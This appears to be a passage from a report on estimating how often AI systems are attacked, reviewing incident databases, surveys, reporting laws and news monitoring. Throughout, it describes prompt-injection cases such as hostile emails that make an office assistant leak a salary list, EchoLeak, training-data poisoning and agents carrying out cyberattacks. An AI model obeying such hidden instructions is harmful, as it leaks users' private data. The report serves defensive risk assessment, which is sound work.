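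The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that ATLAS has weak coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and systems in which several agents work together. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. Relying on documented attacks would be an advantage for an attack history, but ATLAS does so only partly, because MITRE also lists techniques that nobody has used outside a laboratory.

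Attacks in which AI is only the tool mostly belong in ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But the same release also includes techniques that focus on AI, so the assessors should search both catalogues and sort the results themselves.

### Technique maturity

Since September 2025 MITRE has given each ATLAS technique a maturity level based on how strong the evidence is that it works. A *feasible* technique has worked in research, as with the stop-sign stickers. A *demonstrated* technique has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, as with the EchoLeak email. A threat actor has used a *realized* technique in a real incident, as with the users who provoked Tay.

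This is close to the distinction an attack history needs, but it applies to techniques rather than events. One real use is enough to make a technique realized, so the label doesn't show whether attackers have used it once or ten thousand times, or whether they used it on anything like an office assistant. Someone who gets a shop's chatbot to promise a car for a dollar has used prompt injection on a live system, but that is weak evidence that outsiders are stealing files by email. The assessors should look up the case studies behind a label before they rely on it.

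MITRE's release notes do not include the number of techniques at each level. The data file lists each technique's level, so anyone can count them with a few lines of code. Cunningham and Dotter also describe a website filter that shows one level at a time. MITRE separately labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. For an attack history, the number of incidents is the more useful of the two counts. The assessors should note which version they used, because next month's version may differ.

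### The AI Incident Database

According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms as incidents, so its editors do not have to establish that a report is true. A harm that someone only anticipates is an "issue", and an event that resembles an existing incident and involves the same system may become a "variant" of it. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database, and volunteers contribute the reports, many of them news stories.

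Nearly every entry has a title, a description, an approximate date, the system involved, the organisation said to have run it and the people harmed. None of these fields shows whether there was an attacker. Editors can record that with optional labels, which also cover the type of harm, the sector and the cause of the failure, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack them. An assessor who filters for malicious intent will therefore miss every unlabelled attack.

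The database also holds many more reports than incidents. In March 2026 an incident tracker run from MIT counted 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents, or about four reports for each incident. If the office assistant leaked the salary list and a local paper and three trade websites covered it, that would make four reports of one leak. A leak at a film studio might produce fifty. Report counts measure press coverage, so a steep rise from one year to the next may come from a few famous cases. The two counts are easy to mix up, and Krawczyk and colleagues write at one point that the database holds more than 1,000 incident reports, which is closer to the number of incidents.

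Failed attacks are mostly absent. One of the optional sets of labels, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts an event as an AI harm only if there is someone who suffered it, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. If the company's spam filter stops an email, nobody is harmed, so the email would appear only in the company's own attack history.

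### The study of 89 attack scenarios

Few studies have tried to extract attacks from these sources. Tidjon and Khomh assembled what they call 89 real-world attack scenarios: 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from academic papers. They recorded the techniques used in each attack, and the type of model and stage of development it affected. Krawczyk and colleagues cite the total as evidence of how many attacks AI systems face.

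Tidjon and Khomh found the 60 by automatically searching the database for records from 2018 to 2022 containing the word "attack". The search returned 64 results, including four duplicates. When they read the remaining 60, only 13 involved a tactic or technique from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Merging similar records left eight cases, few of which are attacks on an AI system in use.

| Case from the database | Part played by AI | Attack on an AI system in use? |
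|---|---|---|
| Tek Fog, an app that spread propaganda in India | Tool | No |
| Pro-Russian network of fake accounts that Meta shut down | At most a tool | No |
| Drone that may have attacked soldiers in Libya without human control | Weapon | No |
| Fraudsters who cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million | Tool | No |
| Poachers who got past a South African park's security and killed four rhinos | Target | Probably |
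| Tencent researchers who tested Tesla's Autopilot | Target | No, research |
| Three stickers on a road that made Autopilot change lane | Target | No, the same research |
| Theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by blockchain software | None | No |

The search returned 60 results, of which perhaps one is an attack of the kind the office assessors want. Even that case is uncertain, because the poachers may not have known that software was watching for them. The search will also have missed attacks, because a journalist may write that users "tricked" or "hijacked" a chatbot without using the word "attack". The result therefore can't be used to estimate the share of attacks in the whole database, but it suggests that a keyword search is a poor way to find them.

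The other scenarios need sorting too, because the 14 papers describe research and the 15 ATLAS cases include the Azure exercise. Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. The total of 89 includes all 13 records that the study later merged into eight, so there are at most 84 scenarios. The study reports 32 new scenarios missing from ATLAS, but the eight from the database and 14 from papers add up to 22.

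These problems affect its best-known finding, that attackers most often target convolutional neural networks, a type of model used mainly for images. Eleven scenarios involved such a network, but they include research papers from before chatbots became popular, when researchers studied image models heavily, and the Libyan drone, which was the attacker rather than the target. The finding mostly reflects what researchers were studying at the time and is of little use for an office assistant that runs on a language model.

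Tidjon and Khomh acknowledge that ATLAS was still immature and that the database gives little clear information about techniques and models. Their work is useful as a collection of techniques, but quoting the 89 as a count of attacks is misleading. They also examined 854 software repositories for known flaws, which is separate from the attack record.

A later study with some of the same authors, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), uses the more careful label "threats" for much the same mixture. Of its 93 threats, 26 come from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55, almost three fifths, from academic papers. The team used a language model to extract techniques from over 300 articles, which made a much larger search practical but added another possible source of error.

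Krawczyk and colleagues also cite an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name. MITRE listed 33 ATLAS case studies in September 2025, so the 500 attacks can't be ATLAS case studies. The assessors should check a few entries in any such dataset to see who attacked whom before they use its total.

### What companies share in private

Companies know about attacks that appear in none of these sources. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak before the public did because Aim Labs had reported it privately, and only Microsoft and its customers have the logs that could show whether anyone exploited it. Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet, and how much goes unreported affects what anyone can infer from the public record.

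Other industries deal with this partly through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Members share details of attacks on the understanding that the centre will not name them, and in return they learn about attacks on other members. American banks have had one since 1999.

AI companies have begun to do something similar. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in their most advanced models. This should help the laboratories warn each other, but it does much less for an office that only uses their products. The Forum does not seem to have published any count of attacks from the exchange. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security,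 to share information about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The plan only recommended the centre, so an assessor should check that it is running and that her company can join before relying on it.

In October 2024, MITRE set up a scheme through which companies can submit AI incidents and receive anonymised data about other members' incidents in return. Its Secure AI project has also published material based on members' knowledge. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with the phase that ended in April 2026, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Siemens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on that list. The project also helped to produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, part of a new process for analysing major AI security incidents soon after they happen. Outsiders can read the resulting techniques and case studies, but they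 cannot tell how many private incidents these are based on.

Sharing is also technically harder for AI. Security companies normally exchange indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a hostile web address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Another company can then search its own systems for an exact match. But an attacker can reword an instruction hidden in an email in seconds. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore review ways of measuring how similar a new prompt, dataset or model is to one already known to be hostile. Looser matching catches more reworded attacks but also flags more harmless emails, which analysts then have to read.

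For the office assistant, the most useful private source is probably its provider. The assessors can ask whether anyone has attacked this product at another customer, what the attacker tried, and whether the provider would tell them about future attacks. The provider may refuse to answer or say that it knows of no attacks, in which case the assessors should ask what logs it keeps and who reads them.

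## What can be inferred from a short and incomplete attack history

Suppose the provider says it knows of no attacks on the assistant, and the public catalogues list four on similar products. This suggests that the risk is low only if victims notice attacks, those who notice them report them, and next year resembles last year. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems, but an assessor can estimate how much difference each one makes.

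### Whether victims notice and report attacks

People notice ransomware because the locked server stops working, but the office assistant goes on working normally after it has followed a hidden instruction. The employee gets a plausible morning summary, and the message with the salary list is one of hundreds in the sent folder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists several kinds of AI incident, including model theft and manipulated inputs, that lack a clear route to detection or attribution.

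People can also notice a harm without realising that an attack caused it. If the salary list turns up at a rival firm, the company will probably suspect an employee first. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out six stages between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, and the people who run the database have to pick up the report and judge that it is within scope. If 70% of cases (an invented figure) got through each stage, about 12% would reach the database.

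Most failed attacks are never reported. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers "declare nothing", so there is no register of attempts to compare with the reports.

Reporting is uneven as well. Databases that rely on the media over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' own disclosures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database: public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting heavily dominates, but does not measure this.

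Before the assessors correct for anything that is missing, they should remove the entries that aren't attacks on AI systems.

### The arithmetic of under-reporting

The number of recorded attacks equals the true number multiplied by the chance that the victim detects an attack and the chance that someone then reports it. If victims detect 30% of attacks and report 20% of those, 4 recorded attacks would mean a true number of about 67, which is 4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2). These figures are invented, and other guesses give very different answers.

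| Chance of detection | Chance of reporting | Attacks implied by 4 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 400 |

Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if 0.3 and 0.2 were exactly right, four records would be consistent with an expected number of attacks from about 18 to 170, so reporting "67" without a range would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

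The calculation is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions. A manager who thinks that four records mean roughly four attacks is assuming that victims detect and report nearly every attack, and few people would defend that assumption once they saw it written down. Mengesha and colleagues use the number of recorded incidents as a lower bound on the true total, which is valid as long as the records are genuine.

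An assessor can infer trends more safely than totals if the chances of detection and reporting stay the same, because they cancel out when two years are compared. With AI, these chances may well change. If records double from 4 to 8 because the chance of reporting doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of detection stays the same, the estimated number of attacks has not changed.

A count also means little until the assessor knows how many systems were in use. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of harm without an attacker, in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged the harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations also rose, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the total number of conversations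 in which people sought this support tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but they show that recorded incidents can increase while the rate of harm falls.

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams with the same method. Nobody knows how many people attackers try to reach, so there is no good denominator.

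### What a clean record can rule out

The provider's "no known attacks" gives some information, and how much depends on how many systems the provider was watching and for how long. Suppose 25 offices have each used the assistant for a year without an attack. That is 300 system-months, where a system-month is one assistant in use for one month.

If the chance of an attack in any month is *p*, the chance of 300 months in a row without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, this is about 5%. Any higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so 1% a month is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of system-months approximates this bound well when that number is large.

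The 1% bound applies only to attacks that the offices would have detected. If they detect a quarter of attacks, the bound for all attacks is 4% a month, and at that rate an office would have a 39% chance of at least one attack in a year. If they detect one in a hundred, the bound reaches 100%, so we can't rule out any attack rate from the clean record.

The company's own history is much weaker evidence. Its assistant has been running for a month, and one month without an attack gives an upper bound of 95% on the monthly chance of an attack. Even with perfect detection, a year without an attack would only lower that bound to about 22%.

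The formula also treats every month in every office as an independent trial. But a criminal who finds an email that works on this assistant may send it to all 25 offices in the same week. Offices that share a model and a supplier therefore provide less reassurance than the same number of unrelated systems.

Reporting delays make incident counts for recent months too low. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database, spanning 128 months. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incidents. An assessor who looks only at the last six months of such a database will miss many events that have already happened. The researchers label the earliest phase of a harm "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that harm may already have occurred in this phase without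 being detected or reported.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. To count animals, biologists catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

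Suppose one database lists 120 incidents, another lists 80, and 24 incidents appear in both. The larger database then contains 30% of the incidents in the smaller one. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400. The two databases together list 176 different incidents, so 224 would be missing from both.

This only works if every incident is equally likely to get into a database and getting into one doesn't affect its chance of getting into the other. AI incident databases meet neither condition. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection, take their cases mainly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The OECD's incident monitor also collects news reports.

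Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and newspapers covered 400 of them. One database includes 30% of the covered incidents and the other independently includes 20%. They will contain 120 and 80 incidents, with 24 in common, as before. The estimate of 400 is right for incidents that reached the newspapers but misses the other 600. If both databases are also more likely to include the most famous incidents, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. With 48 incidents in common, it would be only 200.

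Missed matches cause the opposite error. Two databases may describe one event under different titles and dates, and an assessor who recognises only 12 of the 24 shared incidents will double the estimate to 800. AI incidents are hard to match. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for the chatbot harms described above, they got 77 full matches for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general.

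There does not seem to be a published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC and 657 in the AI Incident Database in May 2024, but an estimate also requires knowing how many incidents appear in both. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merged cases involving children from three databases and removed the duplicates. It lists 1,143 cases from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These add up to its total of 1,331, so the figures don't show how many cases appeared in more than one database.

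Capture-recapture estimation has been difficult even in aviation, which has far better records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a merged dataset of air accidents, reports an original plan to make such an estimate from two well-known accident lists. The dataset already included both lists, so their overlap would have reflected how the data were loaded. The paper omits the estimate and states that no statistical model of the dependence could repair it.

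Capture-recapture may be more useful inside the company. Two people could separately search last month's mail for hidden instructions. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20, of which they have found 16. Both will probably miss the best-hidden ones, so this estimate too is probably too low.

### Surveys of people who build AI systems

An assessor can also ask people directly whether anyone has attacked their systems, rather than rely on news reports. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners this in an anonymous questionnaire. They describe the result as the first published estimate of real attacks on machine learning that the media had not covered.

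Of the 139 people, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a "circumvention" of an AI-based system or workflow. Grosse and colleagues then asked for a short description, and most of the 24 cases were something else or too vague to classify.

| What the 24 people described | Replies | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that misled a model | 3 | 2.1% |
| Poisoned training data | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
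| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 | 2.8% |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Only five replies, or 3.6%, concerned attacks on the machine learning itself. Two were about self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had done it on purpose. The other three described possible attacks. In one, job applicants sent spam to game a recruitment system, and another vaguely mentioned models retrained to give false outputs. In the clearest case, a partner company's staff felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. An assessor who read only the headline figure could report that one organisation in six had suffered an attack, when only about one person in fifty reported a possible attack on machine learning.

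The low figure is also imprecise. Even with a random sample, five replies out of 139 would be consistent with a true share of about 1% to 8%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a tool that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them, which may have pushed the share up. Unnoticed attacks pushed it down, and so did the structure of the questionnaire. In answer to a later question, one person described users who tested comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter and shared the results. That looks like a real attack but isn't among the five.

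The survey also predates ChatGPT, and many of the systems it covered were probably harder for attackers to reach than an assistant that reads email from anyone. In a later survey, Grosse and colleagues found that researchers' assumptions about attacks that copy a model or expose private data do not match how companies use AI. The low number of incidents in those years may partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

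The wording of questions in newer surveys also needs close reading. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes a questionnaire item on whether people have "encountered a security issue related to Machine learning during a project". Someone could truthfully answer yes after finding a weakness that no attacker ever used. For an attack history, it would be better to ask what happened, to which system, in which month, and why the respondent thinks it was deliberate.

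### What reporting duties may change

Laws could improve the record by making companies report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Once the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems apply, companies that provide or use those systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model providers can choose to sign, adds deadlines for reporting incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports must include the chain of events, the model's role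 and a root cause analysis. An assessor who could read these reports would learn much more from them than from a typical news story.

She probably can't. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. They also argue that its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. One company's leaked salary list may well be too small to count. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few large developers and the most serious events, and they don't require the reports to be published either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold developers to account when the reports stay inside the companies.

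Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. They seem to have overlooked China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, require providers to report unlawful content and user misuse to the authorities. Those reports may include attempts to get round a model's restrictions, but they mainly concern what the model produces.

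Outsiders will find it hard to tell how ready companies are. In 2025, the Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But OpenAI told the Institute that it had incident response plans specific to AI safety, so a company may have procedures it hasn't published.

If reporting duties do feed public databases, the number of records will jump even if attackers change nothing. In the invented example, raising the chance of reporting from 0.2 to 0.8 would turn 4 records into 16. An assessor should note when each duty took effect and avoid comparing counts from before and after that date.

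California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records how many miles the cars drive without a human in control. Abraham and colleagues could therefore check the media-based record against collisions per mile. A similar reporting requirement for AI office assistants would have to cover the number of emails they read as well as the number of attacks.

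### How quickly records go out of date

Attackers' abilities can change a great deal within a year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, with a person still heavily involved in directing the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations by itself. AI was only the attackers' tool in both cases, but the cases show that a year-old estimate of what an outsider can do alone may already be too low.

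The target also changes over time. Suppose the assistant could only read and summarise for the first 250 of the 300 clean system-months, and could also send email for the last 50. The outsider's attack wasn't possible until the assistant could send email, so only the last 50 system-months are evidence about it. The upper bound therefore rises from 1% to about 6%, or 24% if offices detect a quarter of attacks.

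Old records can also make the risk look greater than it is. A provider may have fixed the flaw that an attack used, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, or a newer model may ignore instructions that fooled an older one. Assessors should note the model version, permissions and date for every record, and ask the provider whether the same attack would still work. The exact wording of a hostile email probably goes out of date fastest. Evidence about motives stays useful for longer, because the reasons someone would want a salary list, for example, have hardly changed in decades.

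If the average reporting delay were as long as it is for self-driving cars, a new entry would describe a system as it was almost six months earlier. For an assistant whose provider updates the model every few months, the entry could already be out of date when it appears.

### Expert estimates in place of records

Where records are missing or too old, assessors can ask experts for numerical estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends structured elicitation, in which a facilitator collects and combines the estimates by a fixed procedure and checks how well the experts' confidence matches their accuracy.

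The usual method splits an attack into steps. For the office assistant, the experts might estimate that outsiders send 20 hostile emails a year, that the assistant follows 10% of them, and that it can reach the salary file in half of those cases. Multiplying these invented figures gives one leak a year. Each expert also gives a range for each estimate. A computer then repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges to show how uncertain the answer is.

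Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can give a misleading result when the steps depend on each other. If three steps each have a 30% chance of success and are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 2.7%. But an attacker whose AI model is good at the first step is probably good at the others, and if success at the first guaranteed success at the rest, the figure would be 30%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence, usually without justification.

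There is little evidence on how accurate expert estimates are. Few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing. The workshop's participants noted that skilled general forecasters can match specialists on some questions, but whether this holds for technical questions about AI attacks is still unknown. Some researchers have language models play the part of experts, which is much cheaper. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the models' estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers, but estimates that were always ten times too high would also correlate perfectly with the truth. Another study they cite found that the models' estimates were biased towards well-documented situations and inconsistent between models. Groups of human experts also disagree with each other, so matching one group is weak evidence of accuracy. Properly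 checking either human or model estimates would require records of past attacks, and the estimates are needed because those records are missing.

Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about experts who work from data. They built a statistical procedure that corrects for reporting delay, exposure and media attention, but found it inadequate on its own for judging risk. They recommend that a panel of specialists use its output to decide whether a type of harm is rare, expanding or established, because this takes less precision than estimating a rate.

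People can also mistake expert judgement for measurement. Abraham and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Mengesha and colleagues make no estimate if the experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. They report instead that the evidence doesn't support one. If the office's experts put the number of hostile emails anywhere between 2 and 500 a year, the assessors should write "unknown" beside the outsider's row and use the time to test whether the assistant would obey such an email.

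## Press coverage and online discussion as evidence of attacks

Attackers have probably thought of better hostile emails than the assessors would write for that test. Some attackers post their tricks online, and journalists report on attacks that worked. These posts and news reports are easy places to look for ideas, but they aren't good evidence of how often attacks happen.

A news story about a hostile email that made an AI assistant leak a company's files will usually give the product, the rough date and the company's response, and the reporter has normally spoken to someone involved. It will rarely give the email's wording or the assistant's permissions, because few readers want those details. Editors also tend to choose stories about famous companies over obscure ones, and about new kinds of attack over familiar ones.

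Online discussion consists of unedited posts by users, researchers and attackers. A forum post may contain the exact wording of an attack within hours of someone finding it. But often nobody has checked that the attack works, and the poster may not mention which model version they used. The people who post also differ from the attackers the office worries about most, because a hobbyist gains status by sharing a trick, while a criminal who makes money from one has good reason to keep it secret.

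### How an event becomes an entry in a news monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in the news. Suppose the outsider's trick has worked on a similar assistant at a small accountancy firm. The first three stages in the table below happen before the monitor is involved, and the other five follow the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

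| Stage | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone at the firm notices the leak and traces it to the assistant | The firm blames an employee |
| Disclosure | A client or member of staff tells a reporter | The firm settles the matter quietly |
| Publication | An editor runs the story | The firm is too small, or the paper ran a similar story last month |
| Collection | Event Registry, a news aggregator, groups articles about the same event and tags them by topic | The articles say "email software", so the event gets no AI tag |
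| First filter | Language models read a summary of the event and label it an incident, a hazard or unrelated | The summary leaves out the assistant's part |
| Second filter | The models label each article, and the event takes the most common label | Two of three articles discuss only what might have happened, so a real leak becomes a hazard |
| Description | A model writes the summary, type of harm and severity from three articles in different outlets | All three repeat the same early mistake |
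| Merging | The system finds the ten most similar entries, and a model decides whether any describe the same event | One leak gets two entries |

Event Registry supplies about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards these yield each day, about 10 and about 30, which amount to roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor does not have to involve an attacker. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The OECD does not independently check the news articles behind an entry, so the entry is evidence that news outlets reported something.

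The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A four-day window works better for a car crash than for a security breach. OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face attack more than a month after it happened, so coverage of those reports could easily have produced a second entry. The monitor also writes its description when it creates the entry, before most investigations have found a cause.

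### What distorts the counts

The best-measured problem with press coverage as evidence is that many reports describe the same incident. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched about 683 million news records and other items, mostly in English and Chinese, and kept 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. They grouped these into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.9 reports each. Almost 30% of the incidents had only one report, about 3.5% had more than 20, and one had 151.

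An early version of the method grouped reports A, B and C together if A matched B and B matched C, even if A did not match C. One group grew to more than 260,000 reports. Zhang and colleagues therefore required every report in a group to match every other. On a test set of 351 known incidents, the stricter method produced 476 groups, 36% too many, so their total of 54,386 incidents probably counts many of them more than once.

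Many articles about AI risk don't describe an event. In a random sample of 2,000 AI news reports, Zhang and colleagues found 193 about a specific incident, 407 that discussed risks in general, and 1,400 that had nothing to do with risk. An assessor who counts news search results for "AI attack" will mostly be counting commentary.

The languages a project searches also have a large effect on what it finds. One licensed collection of Chinese news supplied 177,000 of RiskNet's incident reports, about two thirds of them, so without its Chinese sources RiskNet would have found about a third as many. This doesn't mean China has more AI incidents, because the supplier had already selected negative stories about AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in six countries, including India, Israel and South Africa, but only in articles published in English. For the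 office assistant, language matters most if the company has branches abroad, since an attack on a similar product in Brazil might be reported only in Portuguese.

The evidence on company size and novelty is weaker. *Whose Risks Count?* found a bias towards large companies, but nobody seems to have measured how much less likely a small firm's leak is to reach the news. The effect of novelty is even harder to isolate, because attacks and reporters' interest change at the same time.

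The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports in its monitor into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. For example, if stories about leaked data double while stories about everything else triple, leaks will make up a smaller share of coverage. The OECD also notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

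News editors' choices about what to cover carry over into databases that people compile by hand. The AI Incident Database roundup (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its new entries because they are prominent in the press. The roundup also cites a Guardian article that covered a blog post on deepfake fraud by the database's editors, so an assessor who collected the roundup, the article and the blog post would still have only one source for the claim.

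The totals depend heavily on how incidents are collected. RiskNet contains 54,386 incidents, the OECD's monitor about 18,935 incidents and hazards, and the AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026. They cover different periods and use different definitions, but the largest total is about forty times the smallest, which is a good reason not to treat any of them as the number of AI incidents in the world. Attacks on AI systems are a small part of each. The closest category in RiskNet makes up 9.1% of its incidents, and it also includes weaknesses that nobody attacked. A language model assigned these categories, and in tests its labels at this level of detail were often wrong.

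### Predicting attacks from Twitter

Online discussion should be better than the press at giving early warning. The clearest test of this is on ordinary software, in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, where Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015) tried to use Twitter posts to predict which newly published vulnerabilities attackers would exploit.

The researchers collected tweets containing "CVE" from February 2014 to January 2015. About 288,000 tweets named a particular vulnerability, and 5,865 of these vulnerabilities became public during the study. To find out which ones attackers had used, the researchers checked the descriptions of attacks that Symantec's security products could recognise, and found 77 of the 5,865 (1.3%).

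The predictor used 67 features of each vulnerability, including words in the tweets, the number of retweets, the age of the accounts, the official severity score and details from vulnerability databases. The researchers trained it on half of the vulnerabilities and tested it on the other half, repeating this with ten random splits.

The severity score alone predicted exploitation poorly. Whatever threshold the researchers chose, fewer than 9% of the vulnerabilities above it were on the exploited list. Adding the tweets and database details made the predictions much better. In a simulation that fed in tweets one at a time, 45% of the predictor's alarms were correct, and they came a median of two days before Symantec's first record of the attack. The predictor flagged Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, three hours after the first tweet about it. But for about a fifth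 of the exploited vulnerabilities, the first tweet came after Symantec's record, too late for early warning.

Heartbleed got more than 25,000 tweets, while the median vulnerability got 14. The word "patch" helped to identify vulnerabilities that attackers were using, but the more dramatic "0day" was associated only with published demonstration code. Strictly, "0day" means a flaw exploited before its disclosure, but many users seemed to think it just meant "new".

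Some apparent warnings were mistakes. Tweets appeared to mention 47 vulnerabilities before their official disclosure. Sabottke and colleagues checked each case and found that 11 were typing errors in the vulnerability number, while 13 were real early mentions, leaked by people who knew about the flaw in confidence.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because Symantec's records were incomplete. They covered Microsoft and Adobe products well but Linux badly, so a correct alarm about Linux could count as a false one. The researchers also mixed earlier and later vulnerabilities in their training and test data. In real use, a predictor can learn only from earlier vulnerabilities, so it would probably do worse.

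### Planting false posts

Anyone could post on Twitter, so the researchers also simulated three people who wanted to mislead the predictor. These manipulators could add tweets but not delete anyone else's.

| The manipulator's method | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|
| Posts random vulnerability numbers with random security words | Never below 50%, even with a million false tweets |
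| Copies the wording that people use about exploited vulnerabilities | Fell to about 30% |
| Also gives the false accounts realistic followers, friends and activity | Fell to about 20% after more than 300,000 false tweets |

In February 2015, a website sold Twitter accounts for $17 per thousand, so someone who wanted to spread false posts could buy 15,000 accounts for less than $300. If each account tweeted 20 to 50 times, together they could send 300,000 to 750,000 tweets without any one account looking unusually busy. Accounts with convincing followers would have cost more. Writing so many plausible posts may have been the hardest part at the time, but a chatbot can now do it.

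The researchers found that they could limit the predictor to the most informative users without making it less accurate. This would exclude most newly bought accounts, but it would also make each trusted account more valuable to hijack. An assessor who follows twenty good security researchers faces the same hijacking risk on a smaller scale, and should be suspicious if one of them makes an unusual claim.

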